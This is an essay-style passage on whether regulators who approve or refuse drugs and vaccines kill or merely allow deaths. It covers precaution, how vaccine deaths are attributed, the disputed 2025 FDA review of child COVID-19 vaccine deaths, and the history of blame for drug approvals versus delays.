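With a harm weight of 1, the agency should approve the drug under either baseline. With a harm weight of 3, the two baselines give opposite answers for any drug that causes between about 3.3 and 30 deaths for every ten it prevents. If the baseline is a world with no regulator, the agency would have to approve a drug that killed 29 people and saved ten, because refusing would count as killing the ten. An agency that could choose its baseline after seeing the figures could justify a wide range of decisions.

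Asking whether the deaths would have happened if the agency had never existed is a flawed test of whether it only allowed them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In an example from Shelly Kagan, a king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. The king only allows him to die, yet if the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer who tortures someone to death when a colleague would otherwise have done exactly the same. The officer plainly killed the victim, even though the victim would have died without him.

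A world without drug regulators is also hard to describe. Doctors and patients trust new drugs partly because an agency has checked them, so without one, fewer people might buy this drug. Companies might run smaller trials, and courts might award more damages. Any estimate of how many patients would have taken the drug, and so of how many a refusal kills, depends on guesses about all of these effects.

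### Removing a barrier

The ban on unlicensed drugs is a barrier between patients and dangerous side effects, so approving a drug resembles the disputed cases in which someone removes a barrier to harm. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan considers a Dutch boy who plugs a crack in a dyke with his finger but gets tired and leaves. The dyke bursts and people drown. McMahan thinks the boy lets them die, because he only stops giving help that depended on his continued effort.

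In another of McMahan's cases, a worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poison into a town's water. A year later the worker returns and removes the seal, and people die. The worker kills them, because the protection was complete and would have lasted without further help. Who removes the barrier also matters. A firefighter who moves a safety net to catch two other people lets the person above it die, but an enemy who takes the net away kills that person.

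A ban on unlicensed drugs resembles both the boy's finger and the seal on the pipe. Like the finger, it takes continued effort, because the agency that imposed it has to keep paying inspectors to enforce it. Lifting the ban for one drug may therefore only withdraw the agency's own help. But like the seal, the ban stays in place on its own, without a new vote each year, so lifting it could also count as doing harm. The two cases don't settle whether approving a drug does harm or only allows it, because they depend on details that a legal rule does not clearly have.

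Some refusals are easier to classify. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns does more than fail to help. An agency does something similar when it forbids a willing company to sell the drug to a patient who wants to buy it with their own money. Woollard's account, which depends partly on who owns the barrier or the means of rescue, supports this. A public health service that declines to pay for the same drug is different, because it withholds its own resources and leaves the patient free to buy the drug elsewhere. Patients who cannot afford the drug may die in either case, but the ban also stops those who could have bought it.

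An agency that withdraws a drug already on sale causes the deaths of patients who would have survived on it, if the baseline is continued sale. If the baseline is instead an untreated disease, the agency only stops letting the company help them. The withdrawal may look even worse when the drug has kept patients well for years, since they have planned their lives around it.

If a drug improves the prospects of every patient who takes it, and those patients are willing and well informed, deaths from it need little extra weight, so the choice of baseline matters much less. If it makes some patients' prospects worse, the agency still has a duty to protect them, even though a company is selling the drug.

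### Does precaution favour doing nothing?

Regulators often defend a refusal by appealing to the precautionary principle, the idea that officials should guard against serious harm before they are certain of the danger. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a modest version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Strong versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

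In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option. It forbids an agency to approve a new drug that might have fatal side effects, but it also forbids the agency to reject the drug, since patients may die of the disease without it. Banning the insecticide DDT may protect people from the chemical but expose them to malaria. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They may fear losses from something new more than they regret missing its benefits, or assume that nature is usually safe.

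Sunstein's objection is closely related to the baseline problem. A strong precautionary principle supports refusing a drug only if deaths from the drug are treated as the danger and deaths from the disease as the background. Someone could just as easily treat deaths from the disease as the danger and demand proof that a delay would be safe.

In the death penalty debate, for example, some opponents argued that governments should stop executing people unless someone could show that executions deterred murder. Sunstein and Vermeule suggested a "mirror-image precautionary principle", under which reasonable doubt about deterrence would not be enough to reject executions if there were a significant possibility that they saved many lives. Both sides appealed to precaution about the same uncertain evidence. Sunstein and Wolfers later said they were not sure what should follow if the evidence was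 inconclusive.

Defenders of precaution reply that the principle needs limits. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise.

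These conditions matter because looking only at worst outcomes can lead to many more deaths. Suppose that, of every 10,000 children, a disease kills ten, while a vaccine has a 99% chance of killing one and a 1% chance of killing 20. Refusing the vaccine has the better worst outcome, with ten deaths instead of 20, but vaccinating leads to only about 1.2 expected deaths. Gardiner's principle would not require the ministry to refuse, because the ministry knows the probabilities and the supposedly cautious option guarantees ten deaths.

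Daniel Steel, another philosopher who defends precaution, argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a version of the principle should not recommend a precaution that the same version would forbid. By this standard, an agency should require equally strong evidence for side effects and for the harms of delay. If it counts a possible side effect on the basis of a few laboratory results, it should count deaths from delay on equally weak evidence. This consistency rule answers the charge that precaution must condemn everything, but the agency still has to decide how much evidence to require.

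A death is irreversible whether a drug or a disease causes it, so another defence, that some harms are irreversible, is not by itself a reason to prefer inaction. But a decision to wait may be easier to reverse than a decision to intervene. Officials can vaccinate an unvaccinated child next month but can't take back an injection, so waiting can be worthwhile if few people die because of the delay.

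The argument is stronger when a mistake could spread. If an ordinary injected vaccine turns out to be dangerous, a ministry can stop using it, and the harm is largely limited to the people who received it. But the ministry may be unable to recall a live vaccine virus that passes from person to person. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that precaution should be reserved for risks of harm that could spread through a whole system and become ruinous. Sunstein also accepts a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes. But a natural epidemic can also spread out of control, so the same concern may be a reason to start vaccinating before researchers have resolved every doubt about the vaccine.

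## How is a death attributed to an intervention?

The ministry in the earlier examples knows that its vaccine kills five of every 10,000 children. Real officials have to work out this number, and they usually start with reports of people who died after an injection. They compare the number of deaths with the number they would expect by coincidence, look for a biological mechanism and examine individual cases. Any of these methods can mislead by itself.

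### Reports of deaths after vaccination

The main US collection of such reports is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS. It is a passive system, meaning officials wait for reports instead of tracking the health of vaccinated people. Anyone can submit a report on suspicion alone. Azarpanah, Farhadloo and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccine hesitancy*, counted 293,609 reports from 2011 to 2018. About 5.5% concerned serious events, including roughly 1,200 deaths.

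The number of reports depends on attention as well as harm. Reports about shingles vaccines averaged about 3,500 a year until 2017, then jumped to 17,395 in 2018, just after a new brand came onto the market. Azarpanah and colleagues note that reports about a new drug typically rise until some time in its second year. Reports about COVID-19 vaccines were also numerous because the original emergency authorisations required vaccine providers to report every death after vaccination, whatever they thought had caused it.

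Many events also go unreported. Senator Ron Johnson (2026), who chairs a US Senate investigations subcommittee, cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of adverse events after vaccination are reported to VAERS. But that estimate covers events of every kind, and people are presumably much more likely to report a death than a sore arm, so multiplying reported deaths by 100 would be a mistake. The unreported deaths would also include coincidental ones, not only those caused by the vaccine.

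Johnson points out that 9,329 of the 39,077 deaths reported worldwide after COVID-19 vaccination, or 24%, occurred within two days. A vaccine that killed quickly would produce such a cluster, but so would families and doctors who were more likely to report a death the day after vaccination than one a month later.

To find possible problems among so many reports, analysts compare how often an event appears in reports about one vaccine and in reports about other products. If a new vaccine supplies a large share of all the reports, its own reports raise the baseline and can hide its problems. Statisticians call this masking. Johnson says that an expert at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, warned senior officials about masking in March 2021. Her newer method produced about 25 signals that the existing one had missed, including one for sudden cardiac death. A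 signal is a reason to investigate and does not show that the vaccine killed anyone, but officials who never see it may not investigate.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Suppose a country vaccinates 10 million children, and 20 in every 100,000 children die from all causes in an ordinary year. Without any vaccine, about 2,000 of the 10 million would die within a year. If the injections have no effect on the death rate, about 11 children will die within two days of vaccination and about 153 within four weeks, and all 153 families could truthfully say that their child died within a month of the injection.

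Some of those deaths will also be sudden and hard to explain. FDA staff cite estimates that 0.3 to 3.6 in every 100,000 people under 35 have a sudden cardiac death each year. At those rates, 2 to 28 of the 10 million children would die this way within four weeks by coincidence.

Now suppose the vaccine kills one child in a million. This adds ten deaths, raising the four-week total from about 153 to 163. Chance alone would move the total by 12 or more in about a third of such programmes, so nobody could detect the ten deaths by counting all deaths.

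It works better to compare deaths from a single cause within a short period. If the vaccine kills by inflaming the heart muscle (myocarditis) within a week, and myocarditis normally kills one child in a million each year, officials should expect only about 0.2 such deaths by chance in the week after 10 million injections. Three or more would occur by chance in only about one in 1,000 such programmes. Officials have to choose the cause and the time window before they look at the deaths, because some unusual cluster will turn up by chance if they try enough combinations.

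The expected number can also be wrong. Parents often postpone vaccination when a child is ill, so recently vaccinated children may be healthier than average. A vaccine could then cause some deaths without raising their death rate above average. Comparing the same children's risk in the weeks just after vaccination with their risk in later weeks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a child may be healthiest on the day of the injection.

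### From a case file to a category

A comparison of rates may show that a vaccine causes deaths without showing which ones. Investigators use medical records, autopsies and knowledge of how the vaccine affects the body to identify those deaths. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden publish a widely used set of categories for rating how likely it is that a drug or vaccine caused a harm.

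| Category | What reviewers must find |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, a specific and recognised reaction, and no other disease or drug that could explain it |
| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing, with another explanation unlikely |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and another plausible explanation |
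| Conditional | More data needed or under examination |
| Unassessable | Insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can supplement or verify |

To rate a drug's role as "certain", reviewers also consider whether the patient improved after stopping the drug and, if necessary, whether the reaction returned when the patient took it again. Nobody can withdraw an injection already given, or give another dose to someone who has died. A review that finds no "certain" deaths is therefore weak evidence that the drug caused none.

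An autopsy occasionally comes close to settling whether an intervention caused a death. Tracy Beth Hoeg's *New Information Disclosed* (2026) gives the example of a fatal brain infection caused by the virus strain in a live vaccine. Most deaths leave no such evidence. Inflamed heart muscle may be a vaccine reaction, but viruses also cause it, and a virus found at autopsy may have done no damage.

Two competent reviewers can therefore put the same death in different categories. They may disagree about whether 15 days is a reasonable interval, or whether a mild infection is a plausible other cause. Deciding as a group gives a single answer but does not make the evidence stronger.

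### Deaths that appear only as a difference

No comparable file exists for deaths from not intervening. If two similar regions each have a million children, and a disease kills 50 in the unvaccinated region and ten in the vaccinated one, the vaccine has apparently prevented 40 deaths. Those 40 appear only as the difference between the two totals.

If the vaccine would have prevented 80% of the 50 deaths in the unvaccinated region, each of those children would have had an 80% chance of surviving with it. By the standard reviewers apply to vaccine deaths, most people would say that each child probably died because they weren't vaccinated. But the death certificates list the disease as the cause, and no safety office investigates the decision not to vaccinate.

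Small differences in disease deaths between the two regions are as hard to detect as small numbers of vaccine deaths. If the disease killed five children in one region and one in the other, chance could reasonably explain the difference, because two regions with identical risks would divide six deaths at least that unevenly about 22% of the time.

### Do people care more about identified victims?

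The American economist Thomas Schelling described the contrast between identified and statistical lives in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). He wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will send many small donations. But if hospitals deteriorate for lack of a sales tax and slightly more patients die, few people will cry or write a cheque.

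In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested whether people donate more after reading about one person in need than after reading statistics. They paid people five dollars for an unrelated survey and invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of the story.

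A story about a named girl differs from a table of statistics in more ways than identifying one person. In an earlier experiment, Small and Loewenstein removed most of the other differences by having people share money with a stranger they knew only by a number. People gave more when a draw had already picked the stranger than when the draw was still to come.

Later evidence suggests that the effect is small or depends heavily on circumstances. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 studies in *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) and found an average correlation of 0.05. At that size, a random person shown an identified victim has about a 53% chance of being more generous than a random person shown an unidentified one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was clearer when the victim was a single poor child shown in a photograph.

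Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the Rokia study with about 1,000 people and found practically no difference. The donations were hypothetical, so a difference might still appear with real money. Rajarshi Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated a 2005 experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, in which people were most willing to help a single identified child. The 2,003 participants in the new study were no more willing to help one identified child than one unidentified child.

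These results make it risky to explain reactions to vaccine deaths only by the fact that the victims are identified. The experiments also concern generosity towards people in need, not blame for causing a death. To separate the effect of identification from the effect of the cause of death, an experiment would have to include vaccine victims known only from a rate and disease victims with names.

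### The FDA memo on child deaths

A dispute in the United States shows how much can depend on the categories. On 28 November 2025, Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines, wrote in a memo to its staff that at least ten children had died "after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination (Prasad, 2025, *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*). He based this on an initial staff analysis of 96 deaths reported to VAERS. He added that the real number was higher, because many deaths go unreported and reviewers had decided doubtful cases in the vaccines' favour.

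Critics objected that the FDA memo linking COVID vaccines to child deaths contained no case details. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) wrote that it claimed the vaccines had caused the deaths without any published analysis. KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 12 former FDA commissioners also criticised the memo's claims. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *FDA Makes Unjustified Claims about COVID Vaccine Deaths*, FDA staff had already reviewed the deaths and concluded that the vaccine had not caused them.

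The staff's own review, dated 5 December 2025, became public in May 2026, when Johnson attached it to a letter to the health secretary. It covers 96 deaths of people under 18. The reviewers classed a link to the vaccine as certain in none of the deaths, probable in two, possible in five, unlikely in 62 and unassessable in 27. They wrote that they had looked at such reports before but did not normally assign a cause to individual deaths. Earlier staff had therefore not necessarily ruled out the vaccine as the cause in each case.

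All seven children in the "probable" and "possible" categories were between seven and 16 years old and had received the Pfizer vaccine in 2021 or 2022. Five of the deaths involved myocarditis, a known risk of this kind of vaccine. The reviewers considered these deaths to be new safety information because the official product information mentioned myocarditis but not deaths from it. Many of the other 89 deaths had causes such as suicide, sudden infant death or blood clots, which the reviewers had little reason to link to these vaccines.

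Prasad counted both "probable" and "possible" deaths as related to the vaccine. The reviewers warned against this, because a "possible" death may have another equally likely explanation. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, a commentary by the physician Jake Scott, concludes that the review does not support the memo. Scott is right about the memo's phrase "because of" and its claim that ten was a minimum, but the review does support Prasad's more basic point that the vaccine had probably killed some children.

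### Did staff lower the count?

Emails that Johnson (2026) released in June 2026 show that Prasad's figure of ten deaths came from staff. On 22 November 2025, six days before his memo, they told him that ten deaths were probably or possibly due to the vaccine. By 5 December they had reclassified three of the ten as "unlikely" or "unassessable".

Hoeg was a senior adviser at the FDA during the analysis and had first raised the deaths with its vaccine staff. She says the 22 November email gave no sign that the count was preliminary, and she asks whether staff faced internal pressure to lower it after someone leaked the memo. Prasad, however, called the analysis initial in his memo. Johnson wrote that the reason for the change "remains to be seen".

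Hoeg questions two of the exclusions. One is the death of an eight-year-old girl who developed a fever 26 days after vaccination and died 11 days later. Her death certificate listed severe myocarditis as the cause and the COVID-19 virus as a significant contributing factor. The reviewers had no autopsy report, despite repeated requests, and could not tell whether the fever was an early sign of myocarditis or a separate infection. Hoeg objects that the symptoms began within 28 days, even though the death came later. "Unassessable" seems a reasonable category for so little evidence, but it doesn't rule out the vaccine as the cause.

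The exclusion of a 15-year-old boy is harder to defend. Six days after his second dose, he jumped from a rope swing, surfaced and laughed, then became unresponsive in the water and drowned. The autopsy report described myocarditis as the most likely reason he became unresponsive. There was also evidence of an inherited heart condition. The "possible" category seems to fit his death, since it allows for another explanation.

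The FDA reviewers' other decisions do not suggest that they were trying to protect the vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had concluded that a bacterial infection killed a 13-year-old boy who died three days after his second dose. Pathologists who had published the case replied that the bacteria had spread after his death. The FDA reviewers thought the pathologists might well be right and classed the death as probably due to the vaccine.

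The reviewers were more cautious about a 16-year-old boy from the same publication. The CDC had found parvovirus B19 in his heart, and he had an unusual coronary artery that can cause sudden death. James Gill, one of the pathologists, considers the virus irrelevant, because it persists in about half of all people and causes a different pattern of damage. A heart specialist on the FDA team thought the virus could be either the cause or a harmless remnant, and the reviewers settled on "possible".

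The document seems to have been revised in a hurry. The main text lists seven probable or possible deaths, the table of contents eight, and an appendix heading ten. The summary also states that autopsy reports were available for all seven, although one girl was examined only externally. These errors show that the count changed, but not why. To show improper pressure, investigators would need messages or testimony about how staff decided to move the three cases.

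The difference between seven and ten also matters less than it seems. Suppose each "probable" death had an 80% chance of being due to the vaccine and each "possible" death a 50% chance. The seven would represent about four vaccine deaths. If all three reclassified cases had been "possible", the ten would represent between five and six. But even a 3% chance for each of the 62 "unlikely" deaths would add about two more. The reviewers stress that the categories do not correspond to measured probabilities, so these figures only illustrate why a count of labels is not an estimate of vaccine deaths.

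Further records appeared in November 2026. According to *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (Raflik, 2026), the FDA reviewed 88 reported deaths of young adults in a February 2026 memo and classed three as possibly related to the vaccines. The three were women aged 19, 20 and 21 who developed myocarditis after a second dose. The memo was supposed to cover ages 18 to 24, but an official noticed in March that it had left out the 24-year-olds. Chairman Johnson is still seeking other records of the FDA's reviews.

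### What the count leaves out

The FDA review does not give a death rate for vaccinated children or the data needed to calculate one. Seven deaths would mean a risk of 70 in a million if 100,000 children had been vaccinated, but 0.7 in a million if 10 million had. The review reports that manufacturers had distributed about 138 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines for US children under 12, but some may never have been used, and only one of the seven children was under 12. The other six were old enough to receive the same product as adults, and there was no separate count of doses for their age group.

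Studies that start with a defined population can help. Scott cites a Korean study of 3.7 million adolescents that confirmed 184 cases of heart inflammation after vaccination and reported no deaths. By the rule of three, zero deaths among 3.7 million people is compatible with a risk of up to about 0.8 in a million. He also cites a study in which none of 333 young patients at 38 US hospitals died of heart problems. But hospital studies can miss people who die before reaching one, as three of the seven children in the FDA review did.

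A count of vaccine deaths also leaves out the deaths that vaccination prevented. Suppose 10 million children were vaccinated and seven died from it. If COVID-19 would otherwise have killed five in a million of them, and the vaccine prevented 80% of those deaths, it saved 40 children, nearly six for each one it killed. If the disease would have killed only one in a million, the vaccine saved eight. A simple comparison of deaths would then barely justify vaccinating, and a harm weight of 2, which counts each vaccine death twice, would not justify it.

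Prasad accepted that the number of vaccine deaths could not settle this. He wrote that nobody had reliable data on how many healthy children the vaccines had saved, and "we do not know if we saved lives on balance". He also objected to comparing myocarditis after vaccination with myocarditis after infection. Studies often measure the risk after infection among people who sought medical care, which makes infection look more dangerous than it is for most people. Vaccinated people can also still catch the virus, so the proper comparison is between vaccination followed by possible infection and possible infection without vaccination. That comparison also has to include any protection the vaccine gives against severe illness.

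The balance can differ between children and over time. A child with a serious lung disease may gain much more from a dose than a healthy boy of 16, who is in the group at greatest risk of myocarditis. The seven children were vaccinated in 2021 and 2022, when fewer children had immunity from an earlier infection. Even a reliable estimate of lives saved and lost in those years would not show whether a child should get another dose in 2026.

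## Are regulators blamed more for harmful approvals than for delay?

Critics of drug regulation argue that officials are too cautious because people blame them when an approved drug kills somebody but hardly notice when a good drug arrives late. For example, the FDA had files on 96 children who died after COVID-19 vaccination, but no agency keeps such files on patients who die while waiting for a drug. Their argument was fair about American politics in the 1960s and early 1970s. It is much less true today of drugs for fatal diseases, because patients have found ways to draw attention to the harm caused by delay.

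### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by rejecting or delaying one that does more good than harm. Approving a useless drug is an error of the first kind, even if the drug seems safe. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976, gave an example in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1974). In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors often gave pregnant women the hormone DES to prevent miscarriage, although no well-controlled study had shown that it worked. Later trials showed that it did not, and in 1971 a researcher found that the women's daughters had an unusually high rate of vaginal cancer. Nobody could have foreseen the cancers, but a proper trial could have shown that the women were taking a risk without any benefit.

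Delaying a good drug can cause deaths, just as waiting for more data on a vaccine can. But deaths from a drug do not by themselves show that approving it was a mistake, because that also depends on what the drug is for. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, mostly in Europe. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman reports that an FDA lawyer told him thalidomide would have been on the market if it cured leukaemia. It is now an effective treatment for another blood cancer, multiple myeloma, according to the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*.

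### Why officials might prefer delay

The economist Milton Friedman made a well-known version of the argument, quoted on the economics website Econlib. He said that if an FDA employee rejects a drug that would have saved millions of lives, nobody will know about those lives and nothing will happen to the employee, but an employee who approves another thalidomide will face public criticism and lose their job.

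Suppose an official expects nine times as much blame for approving a bad drug as for rejecting a good one. To minimise expected blame, the official should approve a drug only if there is less than a 10% chance that it is bad. But if the two mistakes would do equal harm to patients, approval is better for patients whenever that chance is below 50%. An official who minimises blame would therefore reject drugs with a 10% to 50% chance of being bad, even though approving them would do less expected harm.

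Officials can also gain from refusing approval. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who kept thalidomide off the American market, became a national hero and received a medal from President Kennedy. She deserved it, since the company had not tested the drug adequately, but it is hard to think of an official who became a national hero by approving something quickly.

Congress has often expanded the FDA's powers after disasters, according to Truth on the Market's *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023). Thalidomide led to the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that new drugs worked and gave the FDA control over trials in people.

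In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, the lawyer Sam Kazman argued for faster approvals by asking how many people died yesterday waiting for a newly approved drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. This is a good question about one successful drug, but a poor measure of the whole system because it leaves out the people whom the same reviews protected from drugs that failed.

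### Schmidt's complaint about Congress

In 1974, Schmidt complained that Congress was sending FDA staff an unmistakable message against approving new drugs. According to Seidman, he said that hearings to criticise approvals had been so frequent in the previous ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. Yet the FDA could not find any hearing in its history about "the failure of FDA to approve a new drug".

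Seidman's explanation was that Congress favours identified victims over statistical ones. Members can show pictures of people a drug has injured and invite the victims' families to testify. Hearings also depended on publicity, and one congressional aide told Seidman there was no sense in holding them without press coverage.

Schmidt had an interest in making this complaint, because it turned criticism of his agency into a reason to leave the agency alone. The complaint was also slightly exaggerated. Seidman found reason to think that pressure from Congress had helped the Parkinson's drug L-dopa reach the market. When Senator Edward Kennedy opened hearings on the FDA in August 1974, he described some critics who thought the agency was too slow and others who thought it was too lax.

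Eleven current and former FDA employees, most of them doctors who reviewed new drugs, testified at those hearings about the opposite pressure inside the agency, toward approving drugs. According to Kennedy, they said that managers had never overturned their approvals and had questioned their judgment only when the reviewers wanted to reject a drug. Schmidt replied that staff naturally discuss a decision more when they disagree about it. Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drug bureau, said it was "completely stupid" to think that he or his colleagues wanted another thalidomide on their consciences. Schmidt said in his written statement that in difficult cases the FDA would "knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety".

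The history behind this dispute is better evidence for Schmidt's view than his own testimony. According to FDA staff whom Seidman interviewed, one official had been able to block any new heart drug, and the agency approved none between 1968 and 1972. Managers then decided that patients were missing useful drugs and moved some of the most sceptical reviewers to other jobs. Congress held several hearings on the reassignments, though nobody had held any on the four years without approvals. A 700-page government report found in 1977 that managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline the reviewers, but that drug companies did not control the agency. It contains no judgement on whether patients were better off under the new policy.

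Delay also received some attention later. The GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by Congress's auditors to a House subcommittee, found that approval took an average of 20 months and that the FDA was responsible for 17 of them. The report criticised the agency for keeping important drugs from patients.

### What did the 1962 amendments cost?

The best-known attempt to measure the harm done by regulators' caution is a 1973 study by Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, which asked whether patients had gained or lost from the 1962 amendments. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped after a few years, as doctors found out which ones did not work. He compared demand for new drugs when they first appeared with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that the amendments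 had little waste to prevent.

He then estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. As *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* explains, his model relied mainly on the size of the drug market two years earlier, and it matched the number of new drugs before 1962 quite well. After 1962, the actual number was far lower than the model predicted. Companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

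In Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that patients saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. But he estimated that they lost $300–400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because weaker competition raised prices, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

These figures do not measure deaths. Peltzman tried to compare the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances, but he had to guess how often each would happen. He thought the amendments had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary treatment. Still, he suggested people would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of disaster in return for faster progress.

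Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings in 1973 largely to discredit Peltzman's study, which Friedman had publicised in *Newsweek*. Nelson objected that sales cannot show whether a drug works, because doctors often prescribe badly. This is a serious problem for Peltzman's estimate of waste, since doctors kept prescribing DES for years and steady sales would have counted as evidence in its favour. Nelson also demanded the name of one important drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that he could not name some of the drugs in his estimate because nobody had developed them.

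Defending the FDA in 1974 testimony, Schmidt pointed out that the fall in new drugs began before 1962 and also happened in England, France and Germany. By the FDA's ratings, the number of drugs offering a real medical gain had stayed fairly constant since the mid-1950s, and most of the decline was in drugs that added little. Peltzman replied that the ratings were subjective, and that an unpublished version of the rated list showed a significant fall in drugs offering a real gain.

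William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, identified the specific drugs involved, which Peltzman had been unable to do. He compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. He concluded that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs sooner than it had lost from side effects. In September 1974, Crout withdrew the FDA's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing of value. He called some delay "an inevitable result of the standards set by our laws".

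Practolol, one of the drugs in this debate, shows how hard it is to compare the harm from approving a drug with the harm from delaying it. This heart drug was available in Britain but not in the United States, and it suited some patients with asthma who could not take the American alternative. In the mid-1970s, its maker withdrew the tablets because they had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. American caution had kept a useful drug from some people and protected others from serious injury.

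An economist on a government review panel thought the available evidence didn't allow a firm judgment of the amendments' overall effect, and that seems right. Wardell and Peltzman made a good case that delay did real harm, but neither showed that fear of blame caused the delay. Congress had ordered the FDA to require proof that drugs worked, and collecting that proof would have taken time even if no official had feared blame.

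### How strict should a trial be?

A more recent approach calculates the best standard for each disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat examined the usual statistical threshold, under which an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. A looser threshold lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer good ones.

Let u be the probability that a drug is useless, α the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that a good drug fails. If approving a useless drug costs A and rejecting a good one costs R, the expected cost is

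u × α × A + (1 − u) × β × R

For a trial of a given size, lowering the chance of approving a useless drug (α) raises the chance of rejecting an effective one (β). The best approval threshold minimizes the total expected harm from both errors. It depends on how bad the disease is compared with the side effects of a useless drug. Isakov and colleagues used US data on the burden of disease to assign values to these harms.

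In a simplified example with invented values for harm, half of 100 drugs work, and each trial is large enough to give a working drug a 90% chance of passing at the usual threshold. For a deadly disease, rejecting a working drug does 10 units of harm and approving a useless one does 1. For a mild disease, these values are reversed.

| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Total cost, deadly disease | Total cost, mild disease |
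|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 9 | 90.5 | 14 |
| 2.5% | 1.25 | 5 | 51.25 | 17.5 |
| 18% | 9 | 0.5 | 14 | 90.5 |

The usual threshold is far too strict for the deadly disease and slightly too loose for the mild one.

The real results followed the same pattern. Montazerhodjat and Lo's working-paper version (2015) put the best threshold at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment in their analysis. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5% was too loose.

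A threshold of 27.9% would let more than one in four useless drugs pass. That may be a reasonable risk for a dying patient with no other option, but the calculation leaves out that useless drugs cost money and that patients may be less willing to join a trial of something better once one is on sale. A larger trial could reduce both kinds of mistake, although it would take longer.

The study is weak evidence that regulators are blamed more for harmful approvals than for delay. If fear of that blame had set the standard, we would expect it to be too strict for nearly every disease. A standard that is too strict for some diseases and too loose for others looks more like a convention that researchers apply regardless of how dangerous the disease is. The FDA also doesn't follow the convention in every case, so the study doesn't show how strict the FDA's actual decisions are.

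### AIDS and accelerated approval

In October 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Some lay on the ground with cardboard tombstones that blamed the agency for their deaths. These patients knew they were likely to die and said so on television, whereas Friedman had assumed that nobody would know who died because of a delay.

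The FDA was already preparing faster procedures for life-threatening illnesses and published them that month. In 1992, it added accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it will probably help, such as a rise in a patient's immune cells, before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run further trials, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if those trials fail. The agency accepts a higher risk of approving a useless drug to reduce the risk of delaying a good one.

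In 1996, FDA officials told Congress that their agency had been the first in the world to approve five of the six antiviral drugs for AIDS. They also cited a GAO finding that by 1994 the FDA was reviewing drugs faster than Britain, the country Wardell had compared it with unfavourably. The officials were defending their record, but the change since the 1970s was real. A 2008 article, *Regulatory Concerns Fuel Hunger in Congress for FDA Reform*, attributes the reforms of the 1990s to public anger during the HIV epidemic.

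### Reputation and deadlines

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a broader explanation of the FDA's behaviour than fear of hearings. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the agency's influence depends on its reputation with several audiences, including doctors, scientists, drug companies, patients and Congress. A harmful approval can damage that reputation for decades and is hard to undo once doctors are prescribing the drug, whereas officials can end a delay at any time by approving the drug. Officials therefore have a reason to be cautious, but a weaker one when an important audience is angry about waiting.

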